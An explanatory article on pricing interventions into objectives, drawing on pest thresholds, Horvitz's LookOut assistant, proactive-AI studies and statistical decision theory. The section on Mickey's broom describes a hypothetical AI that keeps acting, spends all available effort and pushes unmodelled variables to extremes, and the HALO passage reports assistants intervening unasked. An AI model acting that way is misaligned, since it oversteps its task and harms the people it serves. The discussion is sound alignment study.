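# Charging an objective for intervention: how action costs decide which problems are worth fixing

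## What does it mean to charge an objective for intervening?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule for scoring outcomes. A system with an objective predicts what each available action would lead to and takes one with a high predicted score. Economists use objectives in much the same way to compare plans.

Many automated systems find and fix problems, such as bugs in a program, errors in a text or worn parts in a factory. Each fix is an intervention, meaning a change the system makes to something that would otherwise have stayed as it was. The obvious objective for such a system is the number of problems it fixes, or the total benefit of fixing them. This is a gross objective because it leaves out the cost of intervening. To charge the objective for intervening is to subtract that cost, which makes it a net objective.

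This makes the most difference for small problems. Under a gross objective, a repair with any benefit raises the score, so no problem is too small to fix. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, has this defect. Nate Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, points out that a machine strictly following the law would have to act against the smallest risk of the slightest harm, causing enormous disruption.

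Costs and benefits are measured against a baseline of leaving alone, the option of making no change. Governments use the same baseline to appraise public spending. The British Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, calls it "business as usual". Designing Buildings' *Definitions of business as usual* quotes the manual's 2018 wording: current arrangements continue as if the intervention were not to happen. According to Prospect magazine, the economic part of a Green Book appraisal then estimates the intervention's net value to society compared with that baseline. The baseline includes whatever would happen without the intervention, such as a leaking pipe continuing to leak.

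In symbols, if *V* is the value of an outcome and *C* is the cost of acting:

net gain from acting = *V*(outcome if the system acts) − *V*(outcome if it leaves things alone) − *C*

Leaving a problem alone scores zero on this scale, so an intervention is worth making only if its net gain is above zero. The action threshold is the point where the net gain is zero, so acting and leaving the problem alone are equally good.

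### Ten faults and a cutoff

Suppose a maintenance agent finds ten faults in a software system. Repairing the worst would save the system's users 300 minutes, and repairing the mildest would save them one minute. A colleague has to spend 20 minutes reviewing each repair before it goes in.

| Fault | Minutes saved | Minutes saved less review | Running net total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 280 | 280 |
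| 2 | 120 | 100 | 380 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 420 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 440 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 445 |
| 6 | 15 | −5 | 440 |
| 7 | 10 | −10 | 430 |
| 8 | 6 | −14 | 416 |
| 9 | 3 | −17 | 399 |
| 10 | 1 | −19 | 380 |

An agent with a gross objective repairs all ten faults. This saves 580 minutes and takes 200 minutes of the reviewers' time, for a net gain of 380. An agent with a net objective stops after the fifth repair. This saves 545 minutes and takes 100 minutes of the reviewers' time, for a net gain of 445. The last five repairs would save only 35 minutes and take another 100 to review. The distortion would be worse if the objective only counted the faults fixed, because the one-minute fault would then count as much as the 300-minute one.

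The second agent ignores faults worth less than 20 minutes because its objective charges 20 minutes for each review. A manager could instead have written that cutoff in by hand and got the same five repairs, but a handwritten cutoff doesn't adjust when circumstances change. If better tools cut the charge to five minutes, the best choice under the net objective is eight repairs, for a gain of 536 minutes, while the old cutoff still leads to five repairs and a gain of 520. If reviewers become scarce and the charge rises to 50 minutes, the best choice is three repairs, for a gain of 330 minutes, compared with 295 under the old cutoff.

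The example simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows what each repair will save. A real agent has only an estimate, and often does not know whether the fault exists.

### A working threshold

Pest control has used cutoffs of this kind for decades, and calculating them is routine. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Integrated Pest Management (IPM) Principles* has growers set an action threshold before they take any control measure. It notes that sighting a single pest does not always mean control is needed.

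The number behind such a threshold comes from a formula. David Riley, in *Economic Injury Level (EIL) and Economic Threshold (ET) Concepts in Pest Management*, defines the economic injury level as the point where the costs of control equal its benefits:

EIL = *C* / (*V* × *D* × *I* × *K*)

*C* is the cost of control, *V* the market value of the crop, *D* the damage per unit of injury, *I* the injury that each pest causes, and *K* the share of the injury that control prevents. In Riley's worked case, a plant yields five pounds of fruit at 40 cents a pound, and an average of one insect per plant destroys half a pound, a tenth of the yield. Treatment costs 4 cents per plant and prevents three quarters of the damage, which saves 15 cents for each insect on the plant. The grower therefore breaks even at 4/15, or about 0.27, insects per plant. Below that density, the grower does better to leave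 the insects alone, even though treatment would save some fruit.

Growers usually act a little before the break-even point, because pests multiply in the time it takes to arrange spraying. Riley's examples set the trigger at 90% of the economic injury level to allow for this delay. The action threshold in the general sense is the break-even point itself, without that allowance.

Two variations on the case bear directly on automated repair. In the first, Riley adds an environmental cost of 4 cents per plant for the harm that spraying does to the surrounding ecosystem. This doubles the total cost and therefore the threshold, which rises to 0.53 insects per plant. A field with 0.4 insects per plant is no longer worth treating, even though the pests and the grower's bill are unchanged. In the second, a new product costs one cent and works perfectly. The threshold drops to 0.05, which would justify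 spraying for a yield loss of half a percent. Riley suggests that costs missing from the calculation, including environmental ones, could be a reason to raise the threshold again.

When acting costs little, the threshold for intervening falls toward zero unless the objective also counts costs to others. A software agent that can write a repair for pennies is in the same position as the grower with the one-cent spray.

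### Why a goal with an end does not remove the problem

Even a job with a definite end can need a charge for intervening, as open-ended jobs like "fix problems" do, because the system may not stop once the job is done. A well-known example from AI safety shows this with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

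Eliezer Yudkowsky used the scene in a talk at Stanford in May 2016. The transcript is *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. In it, the broom's objective is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom gets no points for extra water and has only one cauldron to fill, so this looks like a goal that a machine could complete.

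A machine that is uncertain about outcomes maximizes its expected score, and with an objective of 1 or 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that even when the cauldron looks full, the broom's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupted, so a careful reasoner never puts this probability at exactly 1. Adding another bucket raises it slightly. Because any increase improves the expected score, there is an endless series of plans, each taking more effort than the last and having a slightly higher expected score, and the best available plan uses all the effort the broom can muster. This remains true in Arbital's version, even though the broom has a deadline and can count the cauldron as full at 90%.

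In his own talk on the subject, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, says that a broom that is 99.9% certain the cauldron is full will still look for ways to use spare resources to raise that probability, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

A charge on each bucket makes the broom stop. Suppose every extra bucket removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, so the probability that the cauldron is full climbs from 0.9 to 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999. The gains are 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. Without a charge, the broom would keep adding buckets for ever smaller gains. If each bucket carries a charge of 0.001, the broom has the same goal and the cauldron ends up just as full, but the broom stops at 0.999 because the next bucket would add only 0.0009, which is less than the charge.

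MIRI presents a more ambitious version of the same approach. The objective becomes 1 minus impact if the cauldron is full and 0 minus impact if it is empty, where impact is everything else about the world that the broom changes. One way to measure impact is to take a "do nothing" action as the baseline and add up how far each variable ends up from where it would have been under that action. This gives a net objective in which doing nothing has zero impact. Yudkowsky offered it as an unsolved problem, since the obvious ways of measuring impact fail once a machine is clever enough.

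Arbital considers a different repair: telling the broom to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. This removes the reason to keep adding effort, because all plans that meet the cutoff count as equally acceptable. But the rule also allows a plan that floods the workshop, since that plan scores above 0.95 too. The cutoff is also set by hand, with no connection to the cost of the water or the work of mopping the floor.

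The mopping points to a separate fault in the broom's objective, unrelated to probability. The objective leaves out the state of the workshop, which Mickey cares about. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that when a system optimizes many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The dryness of the floor was one of these omitted variables, as was the reviewers' time in the ten-fault example. A per-bucket charge makes the broom stop, but whether it stops early enough depends on whether the charge accounts for water on the floor.

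### What an intervention costs

The intervention cost is everything given up by acting. Open-source software projects show what this includes, because strangers often send them changes and the people who run them have had to explain their refusals. The web framework Ruby on Rails generally rejects purely cosmetic patches that add nothing substantial to its stability, functionality or testability. WordPress' *Code Refactoring* discourages rewriting code "just because we can", and asks anyone who does it to supply tests, since the project can't risk regressions (breaking things that used to work). Worth, a software developer, objects to trivial edits because programmers check a line's recorded history to learn why it is there, and a trivial edit adds an entry that obscures the earlier ones.

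The fullest statement of this idea comes from LLVM, a project that makes compilers, which are programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Under its policy on AI tools, each contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review, which is a net objective. The policy calls changes that fail this test "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. It also forbids contributors to use AI on bugs marked as good first issues, which are mostly not urgent and which the project keeps as practice for newcomers.

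| Kind of cost | What acting gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Work, money and materials | Four cents of treatment per plant in Riley's case |
| Review | Time that others spend checking the change | The maintainers' hours that LLVM wants to protect |
| New faults | Reliability, if the change breaks something that worked | The regressions that WordPress wants tests to catch |
| Disruption | The ease of people or systems relying on the existing state | Other programs fail because a function they use has a new name |
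| Lost options | Choices that were open before | A beginner's bug, which only one person can fix |
| Lost existing value | Whatever was good about the thing replaced | The line history that Worth wants to keep readable |

Whoever acts bears the effort, and an agent's developer will notice it on the bill. Most of the other costs fall on someone else, which makes them easy to leave out. LLVM's policy describes AI tools as enabling more development and shifting effort from the person who writes a change to the person who reviews it. The cost in the last row is also easy to overlook, because people often notice the value of an existing state only after it is gone.

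The costs are easier to list than to quantify. The ten-fault example assumed the 20 minutes was known. Riley warns that estimates of environmental cost are likely to be highly subjective, but in his own case that estimate doubled the threshold. The LLVM project calls the size, complexity and usefulness of a change "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the judgment to its maintainers.

Sometimes a price exists that nobody chose. Yudkowsky's talk describes a hospital administrator whose $1.2 million cannot cover everything on a list that includes a $1 million liver transplant for a sick child, $500,000 to maintain a scanner, $400,000 for an anesthetic monitor and $20,000 for surgical tools. If no rearrangement of the spending would save more lives, an observer can work out a figure *X* such that the hospital paid for every intervention costing less than *X* per life and for none costing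 more. The limited budget implies such a figure even though the administrator may find the idea repellent.

A software agent has no such budget for other people's time unless someone gives it one, so by default it ignores the time a reviewer spends. Someone has to decide how much to charge it for using that time. The open questions are who should decide, and when such a charge puts the cutoff between problems worth fixing and problems worth leaving in the right place.

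## When is acting better than leaving things alone?

An agent that can't be sure a problem exists, or that anyone wants it fixed, can still compare acting with leaving things alone, but it has to weight each outcome by its probability.

Eric Horvitz worked through this comparison in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a scheduling assistant that his team at Microsoft built on top of the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It could then either open the calendar and fill in an appointment or do nothing.

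### The break-even probability

There are four possible outcomes, because the software either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants an appointment or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. Minutes work just as well and are easier to picture. Suppose an appointment the user wants saves them four minutes, and one they don't want takes them a minute to close.

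| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | *u*(A,G) = 4 | *u*(A,¬G) = −1 |
| Software leaves things alone | *u*(¬A,G) = 0 | *u*(¬A,¬G) = 0 |

A stands for acting, G for the user having the goal, and ¬ for "not". If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

acting: *p* × *u*(A,G) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(A,¬G)

leaving alone: *p* × *u*(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(¬A,¬G)

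On a graph with *p* along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The lines cross at a probability that Horvitz calls *p*\*. Below it leaving alone is better, and above it acting is better. To find it, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms:

*p* × [*u*(A,G) − *u*(¬A,G)] = (1 − *p*) × [*u*(¬A,¬G) − *u*(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the gain from acting when the user wants it, *B*. The bracket on the right is the loss from acting when they don't, *L*. So *pB* = (1 − *p*)*L*, which gives:

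*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

With *L* = 1 and *B* = 4, *p*\* is 0.2. LookOut should fill in the appointment whenever the chance that the user wants it is above 20%, even though it will often be wrong. At exactly 20%, one appointment in five saves four minutes and the other four waste a minute each, so the user neither gains nor loses time.

This cutoff changes with the stakes, unlike the fixed 5% of a conventional significance test. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more damage when the user is concentrating on something else. If it wastes four minutes instead of one, *p*\* rises to 0.5. A larger screen lowers the cutoff because an unwanted window covers less of what the user was looking at. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because going without needed help then does more harm.

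*B* also depends on what would happen without the software. Someone who misses an alert will often see the message an hour later anyway. In *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues describe a Microsoft system, the Notification Platform, that allowed for this. For each message, it took the dollar value of alerting the user now, then subtracted the value of the user finding the message later and the cost of the disruption. It held back the alert if the result was negative.

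The rule first appeared in medicine, where the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975 for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This threshold equals *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is Horvitz's formula with *H* in place of *L*.

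Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the rule assumes the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. This assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because they then count the risk of the clot twice. An agent that repairs software could make the same mistake. If a flaw has a one-in-ten chance of causing a crash that wastes 100 minutes, fixing it saves ten minutes on average. An agent that multiplies this average by one in ten again will value the repair at one minute and leave alone flaws that it should fix.

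### A flat cost on every action

So far, acting has cost nothing when the user wants it. Many interventions have a cost either way, like the 20 minutes of review for each repair in the ten-fault example. Suppose that a secretary checks every appointment LookOut makes and takes *k* minutes to do it. Acting now gains *B* − *k* when the user wants the appointment and loses *L* + *k* when they don't. These still add up to *L* + *B*, so only the top of the fraction changes:

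*p*\* = (*L* + *k*) / (*L* + *B*) = (1 + *k*) / 5

A one-minute check raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, and a three-minute check raises it to 0.8. At four minutes the threshold reaches 1, because checking an appointment then takes as much time as the appointment saves, even when the user certainly wants it. If the check takes any longer, the software should never act.

With a flat cost *k*, the agent leaves alone any problem worth less than *k*, even when it is certain the problem exists. *L* alone cannot have this effect, because *p*\* stays below 1 however large *L* is, as long as *B* is above zero. Without the flat cost, an agent that is certain of a problem will therefore fix it, no matter how small the problem is.

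### Asking first

An agent that is unsure can also ask the user. Suppose answering takes the user 12 seconds (0.2 minutes), the answer is reliable, and there is no secretary. If the user says yes, the software acts and saves four minutes. If they say no, it leaves things alone. Asking is therefore worth 4*p* − 0.2, while acting straight away is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1.

| Probability that the user wants it | Leave alone | Ask | Act | Best choice |
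|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.85 | Leave alone |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.50 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.50 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 3.40 | 3.50 | Act |

Asking beats leaving alone when *p* is above 0.05 and beats acting when *p* is below 0.8, so two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.2. For a question that takes *q* minutes, they are *q*/*B* and 1 − *q*/*L*. The answer is worth most when *p* is 0.2, where acting and leaving alone are equally good and knowing which is right gains 0.8 minutes. A question that takes more than 0.8 minutes is therefore never worth asking.

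LookOut used two thresholds of this kind. Horvitz's team trained its text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and the classifier gave each new message a probability. Below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still open it by clicking an icon. Between the thresholds, it asked whether the user wanted to schedule something, in one mode through an animated character that spoke. Above the upper threshold, it drafted the appointment for the user to edit. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own and have the software calculate the thresholds, or set the thresholds directly.

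Doctors face the same three-way choice, with a diagnostic test in place of the question. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a "testing" threshold, which separates withholding treatment from testing, and a "test-treatment" threshold, which separates testing from treating without a test.

If the user can easily undo an action, there is less reason to ask. If LookOut had a one-click undo that cut the loss from an unwanted appointment to 0.2 minutes, the same as the loss from asking, then asking would never be the best choice, and the software should act whenever *p* is above about 0.05. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of calculation. When users could correct its answers afterwards, it often calculated that asking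 would gain nothing over answering at once. On a household planning task where it had to find out what users liked, its plans satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

Estimates of a question's value can be wrong when asking has a high cost. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on guessing games that awarded 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. When each question cost 0.05 points, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of the simpler rules tuned for comparison. When each question cost 0.2 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An exact calculation would do no worse on average than never asking, since never asking is one of its options, so the method must have overestimated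 the value of its questions.

Questions can also cause discomfort, besides taking time to answer. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 571 American workers imagined preparing a presentation with an AI tool. Unrequested help made them feel less competent and independent than requested help, and made them less willing to accept it. Whether the tool offered help or produced a draft without asking made no significant difference. The effects were small, and the workers were reacting to imagined scenes. But if an offer and an action cause the same discomfort, it should count against both. Counting that discomfort as 0.3 minutes would raise the point where asking becomes worthwhile from 0.05 to 0.125, but wouldn't change the choice between asking and acting.

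### What unwanted help costs in practice

Current assistants make far more mistakes by doing too much than by doing nothing. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in 400 simulated everyday situations where nobody had asked for help. Twenty people judged 8,000 of the responses and rejected 3,575. The model had acted too early or gone too far in 61% of the rejected responses, and had wrongly done nothing in about 6%.

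The same experiment shows how a score that counts only missed help can mislead. Qwen3.8-27B almost always intervened, so it never wrongly held back, but the judges accepted only 55% of its responses. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, held back 30% of the time and had 73% of its responses accepted. When the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash faced the same 623 situations, Pro intervened far more often. This gained it 6 percentage points in accepted interventions but lost it 21 points in accepted restraint. In a similar comparison of two Qwen models, however, the judges preferred the one that intervened more. The situations were invented, so the error rates may differ in everyday use.

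*HALO* counts mistakes but doesn't measure how much harm each one does, and some unwanted help does very little. *Assistance or Disruption* (2025) reports on a programming assistant that intervened 398 times without being asked. Users engaged with 53% of these interventions and ignored or missed 35%. Only 12% disrupted their work. *L* is an average over all the unwanted interventions, most of which users ignored or missed.

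Timing also affects how people receive an intervention. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days as they used an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code. The programmers opened 52% of the suggestions that came after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. When they had just turned down an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%, and one participant said these suggestions felt "like advertisement".

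With these figures, the *p*\* formula can be used to calculate how much harm an unwanted suggestion can do, relative to the benefit of a wanted one, before suggestions stop being worthwhile. If opening a suggestion means that the programmer wanted it, the harm must be less than about 45% of the benefit after a declined edit, but can be slightly greater than the benefit after a commit. Both limits are probably too high, because programmers also open suggestions that turn out to be useless.

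When most things are going well, even an accurate alarm system can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that watch a simulated robot arm and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing, so that it can stop, reset and start again. A correct alarm avoids the rest of an attempt that would have failed, but a false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded and adds a reset. Under the study's cost assumptions, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts.

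In one setting the robot failed at 66 of 481 tasks. A detector that caught every failure but had a 3.3% false-alarm rate would raise 66 correct alarms and about 14 false ones. Although five in six of its alarms would be correct, it would at best do as well as never intervening. The real monitors did worse. They passed 61 of 75 checks using standard measures of accuracy and timing, but none beat never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. A smaller penalty for resetting would allow more false alarms.

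### What if the numbers are guesses?

Nobody measured the one minute and the four minutes in the LookOut example, and utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 can look even more arbitrary. The choice of scale doesn't affect the threshold, because *p*\* depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. Overestimating both by the same proportion doesn't move the threshold either, but an error in only one of them does. The table shows where the threshold should have been if the true value of *L* or *B* is 50% higher or 50% lower than the estimate.

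| True values | *L* | *B* | Correct *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| *L* is smaller | 0.5 | 4 | 0.11 |
| *L* is larger | 1.5 | 4 | 0.27 |
| *B* is smaller | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| *B* is larger | 1 | 6 | 0.14 |
| *L* is larger and *B* is smaller | 1.5 | 2 | 0.43 |

An agent that keeps using 0.2 despite these large shifts loses less than their size suggests. It makes the wrong choice only when *p* falls between 0.2 and the correct threshold, where acting and leaving things alone have similar value. The most it can lose from one mistake is 0.4 minutes if just one number is wrong, or 0.8 if *L* is larger and *B* is smaller. An agent that ignores *L* has a threshold of zero and can lose the full minute every time it acts.

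A designer who sets the threshold directly is still guessing at utilities because, as Horvitz notes, any threshold implies some set of them. Picking 0.5 because it seems neutral, for example, assumes that unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good.

The agent's estimate of *p* can also be wrong, and this may do more damage. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a model's uncorrected probabilities to compare a fixed cutoff of 0.5 with one calculated from the costs of false alarms and missed help. With the fixed cutoff, the assistant offered help on 92% of the occasions that called for it, and 28% of its offers were unwanted. With the calculated cutoff, those figures were 39% and 40%. Fu and colleagues attribute this result to poor calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives a 20% probability that the user wants help, the user does want it about a fifth of the time.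 When they trained a model to estimate these probabilities, correcting its calibration afterwards reduced the share of unwanted offers from 25% to 23%.

Their assistant also spent extra computing time on cases close to the threshold, where better information is most likely to change the decision. About 11% of cases got this slower analysis. The share of offers that were unwanted fell from 29% to 21%, compared with 25% when every case got the slower analysis.

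## How does a priced cutoff differ from statistical significance?

Scientists use statistical significance to decide which effects to take seriously, but it doesn't account for the cost of acting. A repair agent that made a change whenever tests showed a significant improvement, and otherwise left things alone, could therefore make changes that aren't worth making and reject ones that are.

### What a significance test measures

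A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the change has no effect. The analyst calculates how likely a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the null hypothesis were true. This probability is the *p*-value, which is unrelated to Horvitz's *p*, the probability that a user wants help. By convention, a result is significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. In a large sample, that means the estimated effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

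A small *p*-value means that the data would be surprising if the change did nothing. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) presents the American Statistical Association's view that this is not enough to base a business or policy decision on. A *p*-value doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect, and even a tiny effect can produce a small *p*-value if the sample is large enough.

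A significance test doesn't include the cost of acting. The drug warfarin, for example, prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause major bleeding. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, notes that trials of such drugs have usually made stroke the primary outcome and bleeding a secondary one. A doctor can't judge from statistical significance alone whether the reduction in strokes outweighs the bleeding.

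### Two tests of a new form

Suppose a company redesigns a form that its staff fill in. Completion times vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The cost of acting, which covers relearning the form and maintaining the new code, is equivalent to 12 seconds per form, or 0.02 standard deviations.

A large company tries the old form on 200,000 people and the new one on another 200,000. The new form is 6 seconds faster, an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. The standard error is √(2/200,000), or about 0.0032, so the effect is about 3.2 standard errors from zero and the *p*-value is about 0.002. The result is statistically significant, but the company would spend 12 seconds to save 6. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 2 to 10 seconds, so the saving is almost certainly less than the 12-second cost.

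A small company tests a different form on two groups of 50. It estimates a saving of 3 minutes, or 0.3 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is 1.5 standard errors from zero and the *p*-value is 0.13, so the result isn't significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about one minute to a saving of about seven. Taken at face value, though, the estimate implies a net gain of 2 minutes 48 seconds per form.

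Taking it at face value assumes a flat prior, meaning that before the test the company considered every size of effect equally plausible. If most redesigns do little, some of the 3 minutes is probably luck and the company should mark the estimate down. Suppose that it expected effects to follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation *s*. The expected saving after the test is then:

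0.3 × *s*² / (*s*² + 0.2²)

This is above 0.02 as long as *s* is more than about 0.053, or 32 seconds. So the company should adopt the form unless more than about two thirds of redesigns change completion time by less than 32 seconds in either direction. It can do so without deciding that the form works. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out, a decision maker whose evidence fits several hypotheses need not accept one and reject the others.

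A significance test implies a cutoff in seconds, but that cutoff depends on the number of people in the test, not on the cost of acting.

| People in each group | Smallest significant saving | Saving needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 235 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 5,000 | 24 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 19,200 | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 200,000 | 4 seconds | 12 seconds |

The two cutoffs happen to agree at about 19,200 people per group. An agent that can easily collect data and acts on every statistically significant improvement will make changes for smaller and smaller gains as its samples grow.

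### Adding a minimum size

Medical researchers often specify a minimal clinically important difference, the smallest effect they think matters in practice. They need one to calculate how many patients a trial requires, but Manski says there is no consensus on what the value should be. One way to set it is to measure how much a score must change before patients report feeling better. This shows whether patients notice a benefit, which may still not be worth an operation. The cost of treatment therefore affects such a cutoff only through convention, if at all.

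Psychologists have a similar idea, the smallest effect size of interest. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, a tutorial by Daniel Lakens and colleagues, explains how to test whether an effect is smaller than this minimum. A minimum-effect test is used to check for strong evidence that the effect is larger. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, give the example of a study on whether alcohol makes eyewitnesses remember less of a crime. The researchers might decide that a difference of less than one remembered detail is too small to matter in a legal case.

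Riesthuis and Cribbie list cost-benefit analysis among the ways to set a minimum effect size, and *Power to Detect What?* advises applied researchers to plan their samples around effects that would be cost-effective for others to put into practice. Researchers seldom do this. Riesthuis and Cribbie reviewed 60 minimum effect sizes from 42 psychology articles and found no justification for 29% of them. Another 25% were based on the size of effects in earlier studies, and 10% on general benchmarks. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't appear among the justifications they counted, though two of the 60 combined several approaches. A lack of guidance may be part of the reason. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials to help them choose a minimum, and most were able to do so.

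Even a minimum based entirely on cost corrects only one of the two decisions. With a minimum of 12 seconds, the large company would correctly reject its form, because the whole confidence interval is below 12 seconds. But the small company would reject its form too, because its interval extends below 12 seconds. A minimum-effect test still requires strong evidence that the change exceeds the minimum, however much the company stands to lose by rejecting it.

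### Deriving the cutoff from losses

Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in works published in 1939 and 1950, starts from the consequences of each choice. The decision maker lists the possible states of the world, such as all the effects the new form might have, and works out how well each rule for turning data into a choice would do on average in each state.

Manski has long argued that medicine should choose treatments this way. He objects that conventional trials allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better but a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better, and that the theory behind these trials doesn't justify either figure. The convention also treats very harmful errors the same as minor ones. It was designed for comparing two treatments, but doctors often have several to choose from.

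Manski's alternative uses regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available. With two options, a rule's average regret is the probability that it picks the wrong option times the loss from doing so. A decision maker without a credible prior can choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Manski reports that in common kinds of trial, picking the option with the better average result comes close to that minimum. For the forms, that means adopting any with an estimated saving of more than 12 seconds.

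In the small company's test, with 50 people in each group, the 12-second rule does worst when the true net effect is about 90 seconds in either direction. It then leads to the wrong choice 23% of the time, for an average loss of 20 seconds per form. The significance rule does worst when the form would really save 190 seconds after costs. It misses this improvement 61% of the time, for an average loss of 116 seconds per form.

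These calculations explicitly include the cost of acting and the amount of regret the decision maker will tolerate. For example, Manski and Tetenov reconsidered a melanoma trial that compared removing patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them. Removal can cause lymphedema, a swelling that Manski and Tetenov valued as a one-fifth loss of welfare. The trial's designers considered a five-percentage-point difference in survival meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which implies a tolerable regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to meet this standard, while the trial enrolled 1,939.

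### The case for a conventional cutoff

A fixed convention has the advantage of being known in advance. Researchers who have agreed to use 0.05 can't quietly move the threshold after seeing their data, whereas someone who wants a change to go ahead can often lower the estimated cost until it passes. Minimum effect sizes can be abused in the same way. In Riesthuis and Cribbie's review, researchers had set 10% of them after the study, and the timing of another 17% was unclear.

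Significance tests also limit false claims. Suppose a company tests 1,000 new forms that make no difference, each on two groups of 50. By chance, about 25 will show a significant improvement, while about 460 will show a saving of more than 12 seconds. Adopting those 460 would waste 12 seconds per form. The 12-second rule on its own doesn't protect against this, so a company that knows most redesigns do nothing should build that into its prior, which would raise the estimate it needs before acting.

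The philosopher Deborah Mayo focused on limiting errors in her reply to the American Statistical Association, "Don't throw out the error control baby with the bad statistics bathwater". But significance tests limit errors only if researchers disclose all the tests they ran. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that reporting only the analyses that pass the significance threshold makes the reported *p*-values almost impossible to interpret. An agent that tests 20 useless changes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant improvement.

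Requiring significance also favors the status quo, which makes most sense when the status quo is good. Manski criticizes the use of this requirement in an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. Because the difference wasn't significant, the researchers concluded that they had observed no benefit. Manski objects that in early 2020 no standard treatment worked well enough to justify favoring it. The much larger RECOVERY trial later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, so the apparent benefit was probably luck. But doctors had to decide before they knew this, and the right decision then depended on the drugs' side effects and on how often such treatments turn out to work.

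Claims and actions can reasonably have different cutoffs. A false claim in a journal can mislead everyone who builds on it, while a company that adopts a useless form loses a few seconds each time someone fills it out and can switch back.

### When problems become rare

An agent that repairs the worst faults first leaves milder ones behind. People in this position tend to broaden what they count as a fault. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, using seven experiments with a total of 342 Harvard students.

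In the first experiment, 21 people looked at 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue and decided whether each one was blue. One group saw equal numbers from the purple and blue halves of the range throughout. For the other group, the share from the blue half fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onward. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had barely changed.

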